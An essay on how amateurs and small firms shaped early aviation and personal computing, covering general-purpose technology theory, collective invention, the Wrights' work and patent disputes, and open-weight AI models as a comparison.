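# How hobbyists and small firms advanced flight and personal computing, and what this implies for advanced AI

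## General-purpose technologies, diffusion and amateur invention

Hobbyists and very small firms did much of the early work on the airplane and the personal computer, which later became the products of large industries. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this history to predict how AI will develop. They argue, roughly, that cheap access let amateurs advance flight and personal computing, and that if access to AI is cheap too, amateurs and start-ups will advance it in the same way and everyone will eventually have it.

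*From ACS to Altair* (2025), an essay on the hobbyists who built the early home computers, describes the historical pattern. Scattered hobbyists tinker with a new idea until they can sell it. Small firms then rush in to supply other hobbyists and early buyers. Finally, a few firms grow big enough to cut costs and drive the rest out of business. According to the essay, bicycles, automobiles, airplanes and radio broadcasting all developed roughly this way, and the personal computer was the last high-tech hardware to do so. New hardware since then has usually depended on new microchips, which hobbyists cannot afford to develop.

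Len Shustek attended the first meeting of the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of computer hobbyists, in a California garage in 1975. He told Wired (2018) that the club had shown that "individuals could make technological progress" outside big companies and universities, and that the same thing was now happening in AI. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, forecasts that AI will move from data centres to personal devices. Others draw policy conclusions from the history of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) credits it with huge technical progress through broad participation, and suggests that open AI models might do the same. Kevin Xu and a co-author, in the June 2026 op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that open source helped both hobby projects and large companies, and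 that AI does not change this.

Whether AI will spread like the personal computer and whether it should are separate questions, and evidence about one may not help answer the other. AI could spread widely and do a great deal of harm in the process, or it could stay in a few hands when wider access would have been better.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes it easier to invent new products and processes. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a 1995 paper, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate the three traits in plain words as pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning. Electricity is so pervasive that a citywide power failure stops work in nearly every trade. The electronic computer has improved since the 1940s, and so has kept lowering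 its users' costs. Electric motors show how a technology can spawn innovation. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central drive shaft, with the machines that needed the most power closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Henry Ford's assembly line possible.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Once everyone has light bulbs, output per hour stays at its new, higher level but grows no faster than before. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps leading to further inventions.

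Whether the airplane counts as a general-purpose technology depends on the definition. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey offer two in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The narrower one requires that a technology have many uses across most of the economy, and the wider one requires only that most of the economy use it. The airplane meets only the wider definition because it has, broadly speaking, a single use, which is transport. The railroad, the motor vehicle, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship also meet only the wider one. The computer now meets both. Bekar and colleagues judge that it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but they leave the date of the change open. They also insist that the term refers to an evolving body of knowledge and never to a single device. On that view, the personal computer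 is a stage in the development of the computer rather than a separate general-purpose technology.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the wider definition includes too much. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of an earlier book by the same three economists, Mokyr (2006) objects that ships and printing presses each produce one final output, even if it has many uses, whereas electric power and microprocessors go directly into making many other goods. He argues in effect that if ships count, so should the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever. The same objection would seem to exclude the airplane, and it shifts attention from the personal computer to the chip inside it. Langlois, in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, writes that the vacuum tube, the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor "arguably qualify", but adds that they became useful only inside larger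 systems such as radios, televisions and computers.

Alexander Field, another economic historian, doubts the category. In passages from 2011 that Bekar and colleagues quote, Field notes that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is general in purpose and improved only slightly on what people already had. Field also questions whether steam, electricity and information technology have similar enough histories to share a label. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails one of their tests because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows a single-purpose invention to matter a great deal. They grant that the histories differ, but defend the category as an abstraction that helps economists to model growth. That is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker one for comparing airplanes, computers and AI, because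 the comparison depends on details that the abstraction leaves out, such as who did the work and what it cost them.

A general-purpose technology also need not cause much upheaval. Lasers pass all of Bekar and colleagues' tests for one, yet they fitted into the existing economy without the disruption that electricity caused. According to the book that Mokyr reviewed, even steam was a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution before 1830. So AI could be a general-purpose technology and still fall well short of transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Baily and colleagues consider it uncertain how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) will affect productivity.

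### Inventing, building an industry, and using

None of these definitions covers who invents the technology. Comparisons with AI tend to conflate that question with who builds an industry on the invention and who uses the industry's products. Economists call a technology's spread among users its diffusion. The three questions can have different answers. An amateur can invent a machine that only large firms can afford to manufacture, and a large firm's machine can reach every home even though no buyer can alter it.

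*Long-Term Change in the Organization of Inventive Activity*, by Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, uses patent records to trace a growing division of labour, over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, between people who invented technologies and people who commercialised them. As technology grew more complex and needed more capital, effective invention required more skill and equipment.

The opportunities for small firms in an industry depend partly on how its product fits together. In a modular system, the parts connect by known standards, so different firms can make them. Langlois contrasts this with an integral design, "a tangle of spaghetti" in which a change to one part may disrupt the others unpredictably. Modularity lets a firm that is good at one thing take part without mastering the whole product, and it lets many firms try out improvements at once. Small firms are still not guaranteed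 a place, because a large company may choose to make most of the parts itself, and some improvements can be made only by someone able to redesign the whole product.

The people who apply the history to AI are answering different questions. Shustek's remark is about who invents. Xu and the co-author mostly discuss who can start a company or challenge an incumbent. Ahn's forecast is about use, since Ahn expects the core models to keep coming from central data centres. Even the claim about invention has a stronger form, that hobbyists were necessary, and a weaker one, that they sped it up. A recollection of Homebrew published by the Computer History Museum supports the weaker form, crediting the club's open sharing with bringing the personal computer sooner but allowing that it "would have happened anyway".

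### Collective invention

Collective invention is progress made by people or firms that openly share technical results, even with rivals. The economic historian Robert Allen introduced the term to describe the ironmasters of Cleveland, a district in the north of England, in the mid-nineteenth century. Nuvolari's *Open source software development* retells the case. When a firm's new blast furnace design lowered its costs, other firms learned the details through engineering societies, technical journals and conversation, and the next firm to build a furnace took the design a little further. Over many small steps, furnaces grew taller, the air blown into them grew hotter, and fuel consumption fell. Allen found three conditions that explain why firms shared results with competitors. First, engineers had no settled theory of the blast furnace and could learn only from existing furnaces. Second,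 the consulting engineers who designed the furnaces moved from firm to firm and built their reputations by publicising results. Third, most furnace owners also held iron ore mines or mining rights in the district, so they gained when the average furnace there improved, not just when their own did.

These were businessmen and professionals, and they made money, so collective invention does not require amateurs or anyone to give up a profit. Bessen and Nuvolari point to accumulating evidence that it is not exceptional for self-interested innovators to share what they know, although standard economic reasoning suggests it would be. *Episodes of Collective Invention* (Meyer 2003) describes episodes that involve hobbyists. In Meyer's account, an episode begins with an invention or a change in legal restrictions, after which hobbyists and start-ups experiment and share their results through a social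 network whose members gradually form an industry. Meyer's two cases are American mass-produced steel from 1866 to 1885 and the personal computer from 1975 to 1985. Meyer's later work models the tinkerer, someone who improves a technology for their own reasons and sees no way to profit from it.

### User innovation

In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), the MIT innovation scholar Eric von Hippel distinguishes users, the people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, from manufacturers, which expect to benefit from selling it. Boeing is a manufacturer of airplanes, but it is a user-innovator when it improves a metal-forming machine for its own factory. An amateur who builds something to use at home is also a user-innovator, so the category is much broader than amateur invention. In the studies von Hippel collects, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified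 a product, though about half of those studies were not designed to measure how common this is. Many user-innovators give their designs away. They also tend to contribute only once. In a sample of 32 major user innovations in scientific instruments, von Hippel traces 28 to users with a single such innovation each.

*User Innovation*, a 2020 review, gives the standard reason to expect manufacturers to do most of the inventing: a firm selling to many customers can earn more from a new design than any one user gains by using it. Von Hippel responds that users know their own needs, and that this knowledge is hard to pass on to a manufacturer. For example, a surgeon who rides mountain bikes may think of a seat that protects the spine. But he also says that users innovate more cheaply than manufacturers only where the variety of what they collectively know outweighs the manufacturer's economies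 of scale in development. Variety counts for less when a single attempt is very expensive.

### Frontier models, open weights and training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust little by little as they process examples. The amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, is the main cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single graphics card doing 100 trillion operations a second would take about 1,900 years, so developers use large numbers of specialised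 chips in data centres. Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less calculation than training it.

Frontier models lose their lead quickly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), developers recoup a significant part of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though the term is imprecise. A programmer can read source code to see what it does, whereas weights are billions of numbers, and a developer may publish them while withholding the training data and the code that produced them. Lawfare prefers the term "open-access" for this reason among others, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) regard the choice between "open" and "closed" as an oversimplification that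 AI policy inherited from software. Some companies that release weights have motives similar to those of the Cleveland ironmasters. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that models run on, and gains when good free models increase demand for those chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier. Anyone who downloads such a model benefits from training compute that someone else paid for. The computer hobbyists of the 1970s similarly benefited from the microprocessor, which, as *From ACS to Altair* recounts, chipmakers had developed for other purposes. A hobbyist who has the weights can train the model a little further on chosen examples or write programs around it. This is user innovation in von Hippel's sense, though training a new frontier model from scratch still takes a data centre.

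## How amateurs who shared their work invented the airplane, 1880–1908

In 1880 nobody had a job designing airplanes. The people who worked on flight were amateurs in the sense that almost nobody paid them for it. They had other occupations or private means, and many were highly trained in another field. They disagreed about what a flying machine should be. Some improved balloons, while others built helicopters, gliders or models with flapping wings. Even so, as Meyer (2025) describes in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, they had journals, societies and a vocabulary that gradually became standard across languages. The machines were mechanical and fairly easy to copy, so, as Hamdan-Livramento (2018) points out in *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, anyone with the interest and the money could join in.

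### From Lilienthal's gliders to Chanute's biplane

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal believed that an inventor had to learn to fly before building a powered machine. From 1891 he built more than a dozen gliders, which he steered by swinging his body to shift his weight. He published candid reports with clear photographs and asked others to repeat and improve on his experiments. In an 1896 appeal, he argued that the more people worked on flying machines, the sooner someone would succeed (50SKYSHADES, *The untold story of how bicycle design led to the invention*). He died that August after a crash. He also had some interest in making money, since he patented his glider and sold seven.

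Octave Chanute, an American civil engineer who had made his career in railroads, had collected cuttings about flight for decades. He kept quiet about them because an interest in flying machines could damage an engineer's reputation. Short's *Flight is Not Improbable* quotes an 1889 letter in which Chanute asks an old colleague for help and hopes the colleague will not think him "a lunatic". He had concluded that no one could carry out the investigation alone. From October 1891 he wrote 27 articles for an engineering journal on what earlier experimenters had tried and where they had failed. The publisher collected them in 1894 as *Progress in Flying Machines*. It first bound only 200 copies, but the book became the standard reference on the subject. Chanute also wrote to experimenters around the world, passed news between them and occasionally sent them money. In 1895 he received a German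 handbook containing Lilienthal's table of air pressures on curved wings, and he published the table in English.

In the summer of 1896 Chanute, then 64, paid for his own glider trials on the sand dunes of Lake Michigan. He hired Augustus Herring, who had built gliders before, and William Avery, a carpenter. The team began with a glider of Lilienthal's type, because Chanute wanted to check other people's results before adding to them. It made about 15 short hops, and the pilot needed acrobatic skill to control it. After it broke on landing, Chanute wrote in his notebook that he was "glad to be rid of it".

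The team's next glider had twelve small wings. They released bits of down in front of it to see how the air moved between the wings, then rearranged the wings six times. Chanute recorded that each change improved the glides. The pilot now had to shift his body by only two or three inches, compared with fifteen to eighteen on the Lilienthal type. Chanute's last design of the year was much simpler. It started as a triplane and became a biplane when the team removed the bottom wing, which kept catching in the sand. Chanute braced it with wires in the pattern of a Pratt truss, a framework he knew from bridges, and the wires made it rigid without adding much weight. The biplane made about 200 of the roughly 330 flights that year, and the longest covered 359 feet. It had no engine, and its pilot still balanced mainly by moving his body.

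### What the Wrights borrowed and what they worked out

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, had followed Lilienthal's glides in the newspapers. Lilienthal's death convinced them that a pilot could not safely control a glider by shifting body weight. In May 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask what people already knew about flight. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the reply covered virtually every significant text on the subject. It included Chanute's book, works by Lilienthal and the annuals in which Chanute had published Lilienthal's table. The brothers later said these works had given them a good understanding of the problem.

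Most other experimenters expected to steer with a rudder and make flat turns, as a car does. The Wrights knew that a bicycle leans into a turn, which is probably why they paid so much attention to roll, the motion in which one wing drops and the other rises. They were the first to appreciate fully that a pilot must control roll as well as pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). In July 1899 Wilbur twisted a cardboard box and realised that cables could twist a biplane's wings in the same way, so that one side would meet the air at a steeper angle and lift more than the other. The brothers tested this method, called wing warping, on a kite with a five-foot span and a Pratt truss frame like that of Chanute's biplane.

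Wilbur first wrote to Chanute in May 1900, and they corresponded until Chanute died in 1910. Early on, Chanute sent a recipe for varnish and the address of a lumber company, and he advised the brothers to choose straight-grained wood. Wind records from the U.S. Weather Bureau led the brothers to Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina. Their 1900 glider had a 17-foot span. It responded well to its controls and glided for 300 to 400 feet, but its lift was disappointing.

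For 1901 the Wright brothers built a larger glider to Lilienthal's figures, and it produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. Experimenters calculated lift by multiplying four quantities: the area of the wing, the square of the wind speed, a constant called Smeaton's coefficient, and a value for the wing's shape and angle from a table such as Lilienthal's. The brothers concluded that their wind gauge was off by 15 percent, Smeaton's coefficient by at least 20 percent and Lilienthal's values by at least 50 percent. They also thought that a biplane lifted slightly less than a single wing of the same area. If the true figures were 15, 20 and 50 percent lower than the assumed ones, actual lift would be 0.85² × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 29 percent of the calculated amount, which is roughly what they observed. But gliding in the open air let them measure only the product of these quantities,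 so they could not easily find out which figure to correct by gliding more.

The 1901 glider also pitched up and down dangerously. Two visitors to the camp who had worked with Chanute suggested that this happened because the point where the lift acts can jump backwards on a strongly curved wing at low angles. The Wrights flattened the curve and the glider flew better. But when Wilbur warped the wings to turn left, the glider began to rotate to the right partway through the turn. The brothers went home discouraged, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.

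That autumn they set aside the published figures and built a small wind tunnel, with balances that measured the forces on model wings. Within about three weeks they had tried some 200 shapes and tested 38 of them in detail. These tests produced the most reliable wing data anyone had compiled. They used it to design their 1902 glider, which had much longer, narrower wings and a 32-foot span.

A fixed vertical tail cured the reversed turns but could make the glider tighten its turn and slide sideways into the sand. The brothers made the tail movable and linked it to the warping cables, so it turned whenever the pilot warped the wings. With this change the glider made 375 flights in six days, the longest 622 feet. Back in Dayton, they began to seek a patent on their control system.

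The Wrights still needed an engine, and they benefited from the car industry's progress. Early car engines had weighed about 150 pounds per horsepower, but the Mercedes engine of 1901 weighed 14 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights asked manufacturers for an engine with at least 8 horsepower that weighed no more than 180 pounds, or about 22 pounds per horsepower. None of the replies was useful, so the brothers and their shop mechanic built one. On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk. The flights covered less than 1,500 feet in total and had five witnesses, according to strategy+business' *The Wright Stuff* (2015).

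### Langley's money and the Wrights' gliders

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had much more money and took a different approach. In May 1896 his uncrewed steam-powered model flew three-quarters of a mile. Convinced that he had overcome nearly all the obstacles to human flight, he set out to build a version that could carry a pilot. *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (Silva de Mattos, 2012) reports that he received $50,000 from the War Department and $20,000 from the Smithsonian. A catapult on a boat in the Potomac River launched the finished machine on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it crashed on take-off both times. On the second attempt, according to Fourmilab's review of David McCullough's biography of the Wrights, the aircraft rose, flipped over and fell into the river 20 feet from the launching point, and the pilot had to free himself from the wreckage.

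McCullough puts the Wrights' own expenses from 1900 to 1903 at a little under $1,000, including travel to Kitty Hawk. By these figures, Langley spent about seventy times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the Wrights did not pay themselves for their time and already owned a workshop. They also benefited from the Smithsonian's reading list and the Weather Bureau's records, which public money paid for.

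The brothers could glide many times a day, so they could change one part of the glider, try it at once and change it again if it failed. They arrived at the movable tail this way. Their accidents usually did little harm. When Orville crashed on 23 September 1902, he was left in a heap of cloth and sticks without a bruise, and the repairs took a few days. Langley's two launches were two months apart. Each put the whole machine at risk, and neither lasted long enough for the pilot to learn how it handled. Langley had learned a good deal from his models, but a model does not carry a person who reacts to gusts. After his own trials, Chanute wrote that there was "a vast difference between experimenting with models and with full sized machines".

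Low cost explains only part of the Wrights' success. Many experimenters with small budgets never flew, and gliding killed Lilienthal. Langley's money also bought a 50-horsepower engine that Silva de Mattos considers probably his main contribution to American aviation. But his aircraft had no roll control, only pitch and yaw, so the pilot could not have banked it even after a good launch. The Wrights had chosen to work on control, which was the right problem and happened to be one that people could study a few feet above a sand dune. If the smallest useful experiment had required a powerful engine and a catapult, they would have lost most of their advantage over Langley.

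### What the patents show about who took part

Meyer's 2025 paper uses a database of about 14,000 patents related to aeronautics from 1880 to 1918. The database gives a broader view than working backwards from the Wrights, which naturally leads to the people who helped them. Meyer and two research assistants gathered the patents from some 20 countries, using national patent offices, a European database and lists printed at the time. France, Britain, Germany and the United States granted most of them. Meyer's database also draws on a Smithsonian bibliography of aeronautical publications and includes about 2,300 short biographies of people who patented or published.

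Up to 1905 the number of aeronautical patents grew by 5 to 7 percent a year, enough to multiply the annual total by three to five over 25 years. Publications grew at a similar pace. But patents of all kinds were growing at about the same rate, so flight was not attracting an increasing share of inventive effort. Growth accelerated after 1905, and annual applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. Meyer finds that the first increase, in 1906, came mainly from people already in the field and that newcomers entered in large numbers from 1907, when the airplane already existed.

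The patented designs had begun to change earlier. In the 1880s fewer than a fifth of the patents were for fixed-wing designs, and after 1908 more than half were. The designs changed most sharply between 1903 and 1905, before most people had heard of the Wrights' flight and before anyone manufactured airplanes. Meyer takes this as a sign that many inventors were well informed about each other's progress. The timing is consistent with that, since Lilienthal and Chanute had shown in the 1890s what gliders could do.

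Meyer could identify an occupation for about two-thirds of the people with biographies. Around 40 percent were engineers of some kind. The rest included dentists, vets, farmers, clergymen, a variety of mechanics and at least one jeweller. Much of this information comes from British patent applications, which apparently asked for an occupation, so it describes British inventors best. The proportion of engineers rose over time, while firms remained rare:

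| Meyer's figures | 1880–99 | 1900–05 | 1906–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributors who were engineers | 31.5% | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| Patents with a firm as an applicant | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Patents assigned to another person or firm | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Patents that repeated or added to an earlier one | 45.1% | 40.9% | 39.4% |

The evidence about the years before the first flight is weaker than the total of 14,000 suggests. Meyer's figures on applicants cover only about 1,500 patents from 1880 to 1905, and more than 40 percent of those repeated or added to earlier ones, leaving roughly 900 distinct inventions. The database mostly omits engines, and nineteenth-century records are often incomplete. Britain and France also registered patents without examining them closely, so many may have been worthless. Meyer describes the paper as preliminary. These problems are still unlikely to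 explain the low figures for firms, because even a large error would leave individuals with nearly all of the early patents.

Patent records also miss people who refused to patent. Lawrence Hargrave, an Australian who experimented with kites, and Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who built airships and airplanes in Paris, refused on principle because they wanted practical aircraft as soon as possible. Those who did patent may have had similar motives. An earlier paper, *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer 2013), argues that people treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900 as publications rather than as property claims. The 2025 paper adds that inventors probably wanted credit, that patenting was normal among engineers, and that few licences or lawsuits followed before 1908.

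The last row of the table casts some doubt on this. An inventor who wants only to inform people gains little by filing the same design in a second country, because the main benefit is a second set of legal rights. Some of these filings, especially in France and Belgium, were additions to patents in the same country, so the table overstates how often inventors sought protection abroad. Even so, a fair number of early patentees seem to have thought their designs might one day be worth money, and paid to keep that possibility open.

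### Meyer's model of tinkerers

Meyer's 2007 paper *Network of Tinkerers* offers a formal model, based on early aviation, the personal computer and open-source software, of why people would give away the results of expensive and sometimes dangerous work. The model's tinkerers expect no profit and judge improvement by their own standards. Unlike manufacturers, they have no sales to lose when others learn their methods, so another person's progress does them no harm and may be useful. Under these assumptions, tinkerers would rather agree to share their results than work alone.

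Suppose, using invented numbers, that five tinkerers each improve their own machine by 10 units a year. Because the machines differ, each tinkerer finds another member's results half as useful as their own, so those results add 5 units. Writing up one's work reduces a tinkerer's gain by 1 unit. A tinkerer working alone gains 10 units a year, while one who exchanges results with the other four gains 10 + (4 × 5) − 1 = 29. Someone who read the others' letters but never wrote back would gain 30, so the arrangement works best if people must contribute to receive.

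Members also have reason to specialise, including in running the network itself. Suppose one of the five stops experimenting and spends the year recruiting three new people. The recruiter loses 10 units of personal progress but receives results from seven experimenters, for a total of (7 × 5) − 1 = 34. The other four original members each gain 10 + (6 × 5) − 1 = 39. Everyone is better off than before, including the recruiter. Chanute played a similar role in early aviation through his letters and surveys, although he also experimented.

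Standard designs and terms make other people's results easier to use. If the original five all built similar biplanes, each result might be worth 7 units to the others instead of 5. Each member would then gain 10 + (4 × 7) − 1 = 37 units, 8 more than before, so anyone who lost less than 8 units by giving up a favourite design would still benefit. Chanute's book helped settle the meanings of terms such as "lift" and "drag", and his braced biplane gave later experimenters a common starting point.

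A tinkerer leaves the network when the expected profit from a product is high enough. Leaving to work in secret means giving up 20 units of other people's results and saving the 1 unit spent on writing, so the expected profit has to exceed 19 units. If a working airplane would earn 500 units, a tinkerer with a 1 percent chance of building one has an expected profit of 5 units and stays. With a 10 percent chance, the expected profit is 50 units, and the tinkerer leaves to found a firm and do more focused research. Several such departures can start an industry. In the 2003 forerunner of this model, Meyer concluded that the network disappears if the new firms keep their research secret.

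Meyer built the model partly from the history of aviation, so that history is not an independent test of it. The assumption that another person's progress does no harm is also questionable. Only one person could be the first to fly, so anyone who wanted to be first had a reason to keep results from competitors, even if they expected no profit.

### Secrecy after 1902

Until 1902 the Wrights behaved much as Meyer's model suggests. They relied on published work, let Chanute and others watch their trials, and listened to advice. In September 1901 Wilbur described their approach in a lecture to engineers in Chicago. After their 1902 glider succeeded, they became much more guarded. Silva de Mattos writes that they politely avoided Langley when he tried to meet them. The patent office rejected their main application in 1903, but they hired an agent to rewrite it and obtained the patent in 1906.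 They later enforced it in court against other manufacturers.

According to Hamdan-Livramento, the Wright brothers withdrew from the community once they realised that their invention could work and had commercial potential. Chanute was dismayed, and criticised them for learning from others and then refusing to share in return. His criticism was fair regarding the structure, because the Wrights had started from his braced biplane, but weaker regarding control, a problem his own gliders had not solved. He objected to their secrecy rather than to patents, having obtained one himself in 1897 for his improvements to Lilienthal's glider.

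Silva de Mattos argues instead that openness was mainly European. In his account, pioneers in France exchanged experience and even whole designs. Santos-Dumont gave his designs away, and his third airship closely resembled one that the Tissandier brothers had flown in the 1880s. Americans, he says, competed to be first and told each other little, and he blames this for the United States falling behind in aviation before the First World War. He traces the French attitude to the ideals of the French Revolution and the American one to those of the Industrial Revolution.

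The American record before 1903 does not support such a sharp contrast. The Smithsonian, which Langley ran, sent the Wrights a reading list when they first asked. Chanute, an American engineer, did more than anyone to circulate results, and men who had worked with him helped the Wrights correct their 1901 glider. Silva de Mattos credits Chanute with passing on European knowledge but treats him as an exception, which is strange because Chanute was at the centre of the network. The competition Silva de Mattos describes was real, though, and it fits well with the Wrights' conduct after 1902 and their relations with Langley.

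Events in France suggest a simpler explanation than national ideals. People shared freely while flight was a distant hope, and became secretive or competitive when they could expect to sell something. By Silva de Mattos's own account, after Santos-Dumont flew an airplane in Paris in 1906, many of his friends set up factories, hoping to sell airplanes to the French government, and collaboration gave way to competition. The Wrights had gone through the same change about four years earlier, when they came close to a working machine.

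Secrecy did not give the Wrights control of the new field. Meyer (2013) finds that when airplanes flew at public exhibitions in 1908, manufacturers quickly started up in several countries, relying largely on information that nobody owned. Working in isolation may also have hurt the Wrights' designs. They had put the elevator, the surface that controls pitch, in front of the wings to avoid the kind of dive that killed Lilienthal, without realising that this made the aircraft unstable. They kept it there until 1911, when, according to Invention & Technology, designers elsewhere were already far ahead of them.

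## How aviation became a large industry paid for by governments, 1908–1975

The airplane manufacturers founded in 1908 needed little capital at first. According to *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015), craftsmen were still assembling airplanes by hand and in small numbers in 1912. In 1918 American factories built 14,000 aircraft, mostly to European designs and for the armed forces. By 1970 developing a new airliner cost nearly $2 billion.

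### The rush of 1907–1910

Meyer finds that most of the newcomers behind the surge in patent filings between 1907 and 1910 filed one patent, perhaps in several countries, and never appeared in the records again. Filings peaked around 1910 and were falling by 1912, and Meyer suggests several reasons. So many people filed at almost the same time that many of the designs must have been duplicates or unusable, and patent examiners probably got better at rejecting them. Standard types of monoplane and biplane emerged, which left less room for radical ideas. The field also advanced so quickly that newcomers soon needed training, experience and equipment to contribute. There was also little money to be made around 1911, when airplanes carried hardly any passengers, military and postal contracts were small, and interest in exhibition flights seems to have peaked already. These reasons are inferences,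 since Meyer has little data on revenues or on when firms closed.

An amateur could still get an airplane cheaply. Santos-Dumont's last design, the Demoiselle, was a tiny monoplane with a bamboo frame that weighed about 110 kilograms empty, and he gave the plans away. Popular Mechanics printed them in June 1910. In an essay for Make magazine, Michael Schrage of MIT calls them the first free airplane plans. People in Europe and the United States built about 300 copies, and American companies sold drawings and parts for years. The French manufacturer Clément-Bayard also offered a factory-built version for 7,500 francs. The website flyingmachines.ru says this was nearly 20,000 francs less than any other production airplane, which is probably an exaggeration, because Louis Blériot's monoplane reportedly sold for about £400, or roughly 10,000 francs. Even at 7,500 francs, Clément-Bayard sold only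 15 of the 50 it built. The Demoiselle helped make flying a sport, but its low price could not create a mass market because the airplane was unstable and underpowered, and only a very light pilot could fly it.

Companies meanwhile took a larger part in invention. In the 1880s and 1890s, a company or another buyer held rights from the outset in roughly 5 percent of the patents that Meyer studied. This share reached about 10 percent by 1914, and during the First World War companies owned or co-owned about 25 percent. Individuals still filed most aeronautical patents, even in wartime. But patent counts understate the part that companies and governments played during the war, when spending on aircraft research rose sharply while patenting fell because inventors did not want the enemy to read their specifications. Meyer also finds that few of the people who filed patents seem to have worked in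 the new industry, and that most manufacturers started without many patents, so many amateurs apparently kept inventing after the industry had stopped depending on them.

Most of the money that transformed the industry came from governments that wanted warplanes and a faster mail service, and they would have wanted these whether or not hobbyists were building Demoiselles. Schrage gives the amateurs more credit in an essay in Make:. He argues that in new technologies "the money follows the kits", and that aviation owed as much to diligent amateurs as to sophisticated engineering, from the Wrights' wind tunnel to the Spirit of St. Louis, which Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927. He is right about the Wrights, but a company, Ryan, built Lindbergh's airplane, and the argument is hard to defend for the years after 1914.

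### Did the Wright patent hold American aviation back?

The United States lost its lead in aviation within a few years. In 1909 Glenn Curtiss, an American, won the first James Gordon Bennett air race at Reims in France. By 1913 the United States could not field a competitor in the same race. American manufacturers built 49 aircraft in 1914, and no American-designed fighter saw combat in the First World War. Most historians have blamed the decline at least partly on the Wrights' lawsuits.

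Curtiss, a former motorcycle mechanic who built light engines, worked on airplanes with a group that Alexander Graham Bell sponsored. The Wrights shared technical data with this group in 1908, then sued when it sold an airplane that drew on the data. Curtiss had tried to avoid their patent by using flaps on the wings instead of wing warping. American courts held that the patent covered all known ways of stabilising an airplane from side to side, and an appeal court ruled in 1914 that the flaps infringed it. By then, as Mowery points out, the Wright company had largely replaced wing warping with something very like Curtiss's flaps. The company asked for $1,000 for every aircraft made in the United States.

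European courts were less favourable to the Wrights. German courts invalidated their patent because descriptions of the airplane had appeared in print too early, and the French case was still unresolved when the patent there expired in 1917. Mowery thinks this may have encouraged more French and German firms to enter the industry before the war.

In 1917, under pressure from the government, the main American manufacturers formed a patent pool, the Manufacturers' Aircraft Association. Each member let the others use its airplane patents and paid $200 for every aircraft it built. Most of this money went to the Wright and Curtiss companies until each had received $2 million. The pool did not cover engines. According to the usual account, the pool rescued an industry that litigation had paralysed.

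Katznelson and Howells (2015) reject this account in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*. A hold-up occurs when a patent owner blocks other manufacturers or demands more than they can reasonably pay. Katznelson and Howells argue that no manufacturer faced one, because the government dominated the market. In their view, officials invented the problem to persuade Congress to authorise the compulsory purchase of the basic patents, then used the threat of purchase to push the owners into a pool with very low royalties. They add, in a summary published by Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth*, that the Wrights licensed their patent early and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after they won in court. They put the pool's royalty to the holder of the Wright patent at 1 percent, whereas Congress considered 5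 percent fair for a patent that belonged to a wartime enemy. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a page on the history of the dispute, their data show production, patents and investment rising before 1917.

One reply came from the patent counsel of a technology trade association that wanted patent reform. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) cites a New York Times story from December 1916 about Wright-Martin, which by then owned the patent and was demanding 5 percent of each manufacturer's revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Because of the minimum, any firm with sales below $200,000 would have paid more than 5 percent, and a firm with sales of $50,000 would have paid 20 percent. Wright-Martin's president said that firms unable to pay could not make good airplanes anyway. This is good evidence that the patent's owner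 was prepared to charge small manufacturers heavily. But the demand came only seven months before the patent pool, so it cannot explain why American aviation had already fallen behind by 1914. For the earlier years Patent Progress relies mainly on press comment, such as a 1914 report that aviation had been "dormant" since the court's decision.

Mowery also disagrees with Katznelson and Howells. He objects that most of their evidence of growth comes from 1914 to 1916, when warring European governments were buying aircraft, and that they do not address the lack of American fighter designs. He also says they do not explain why officials wanted a pool. This last objection is weak, because a government about to order thousands of airplanes had an obvious interest in low royalties.

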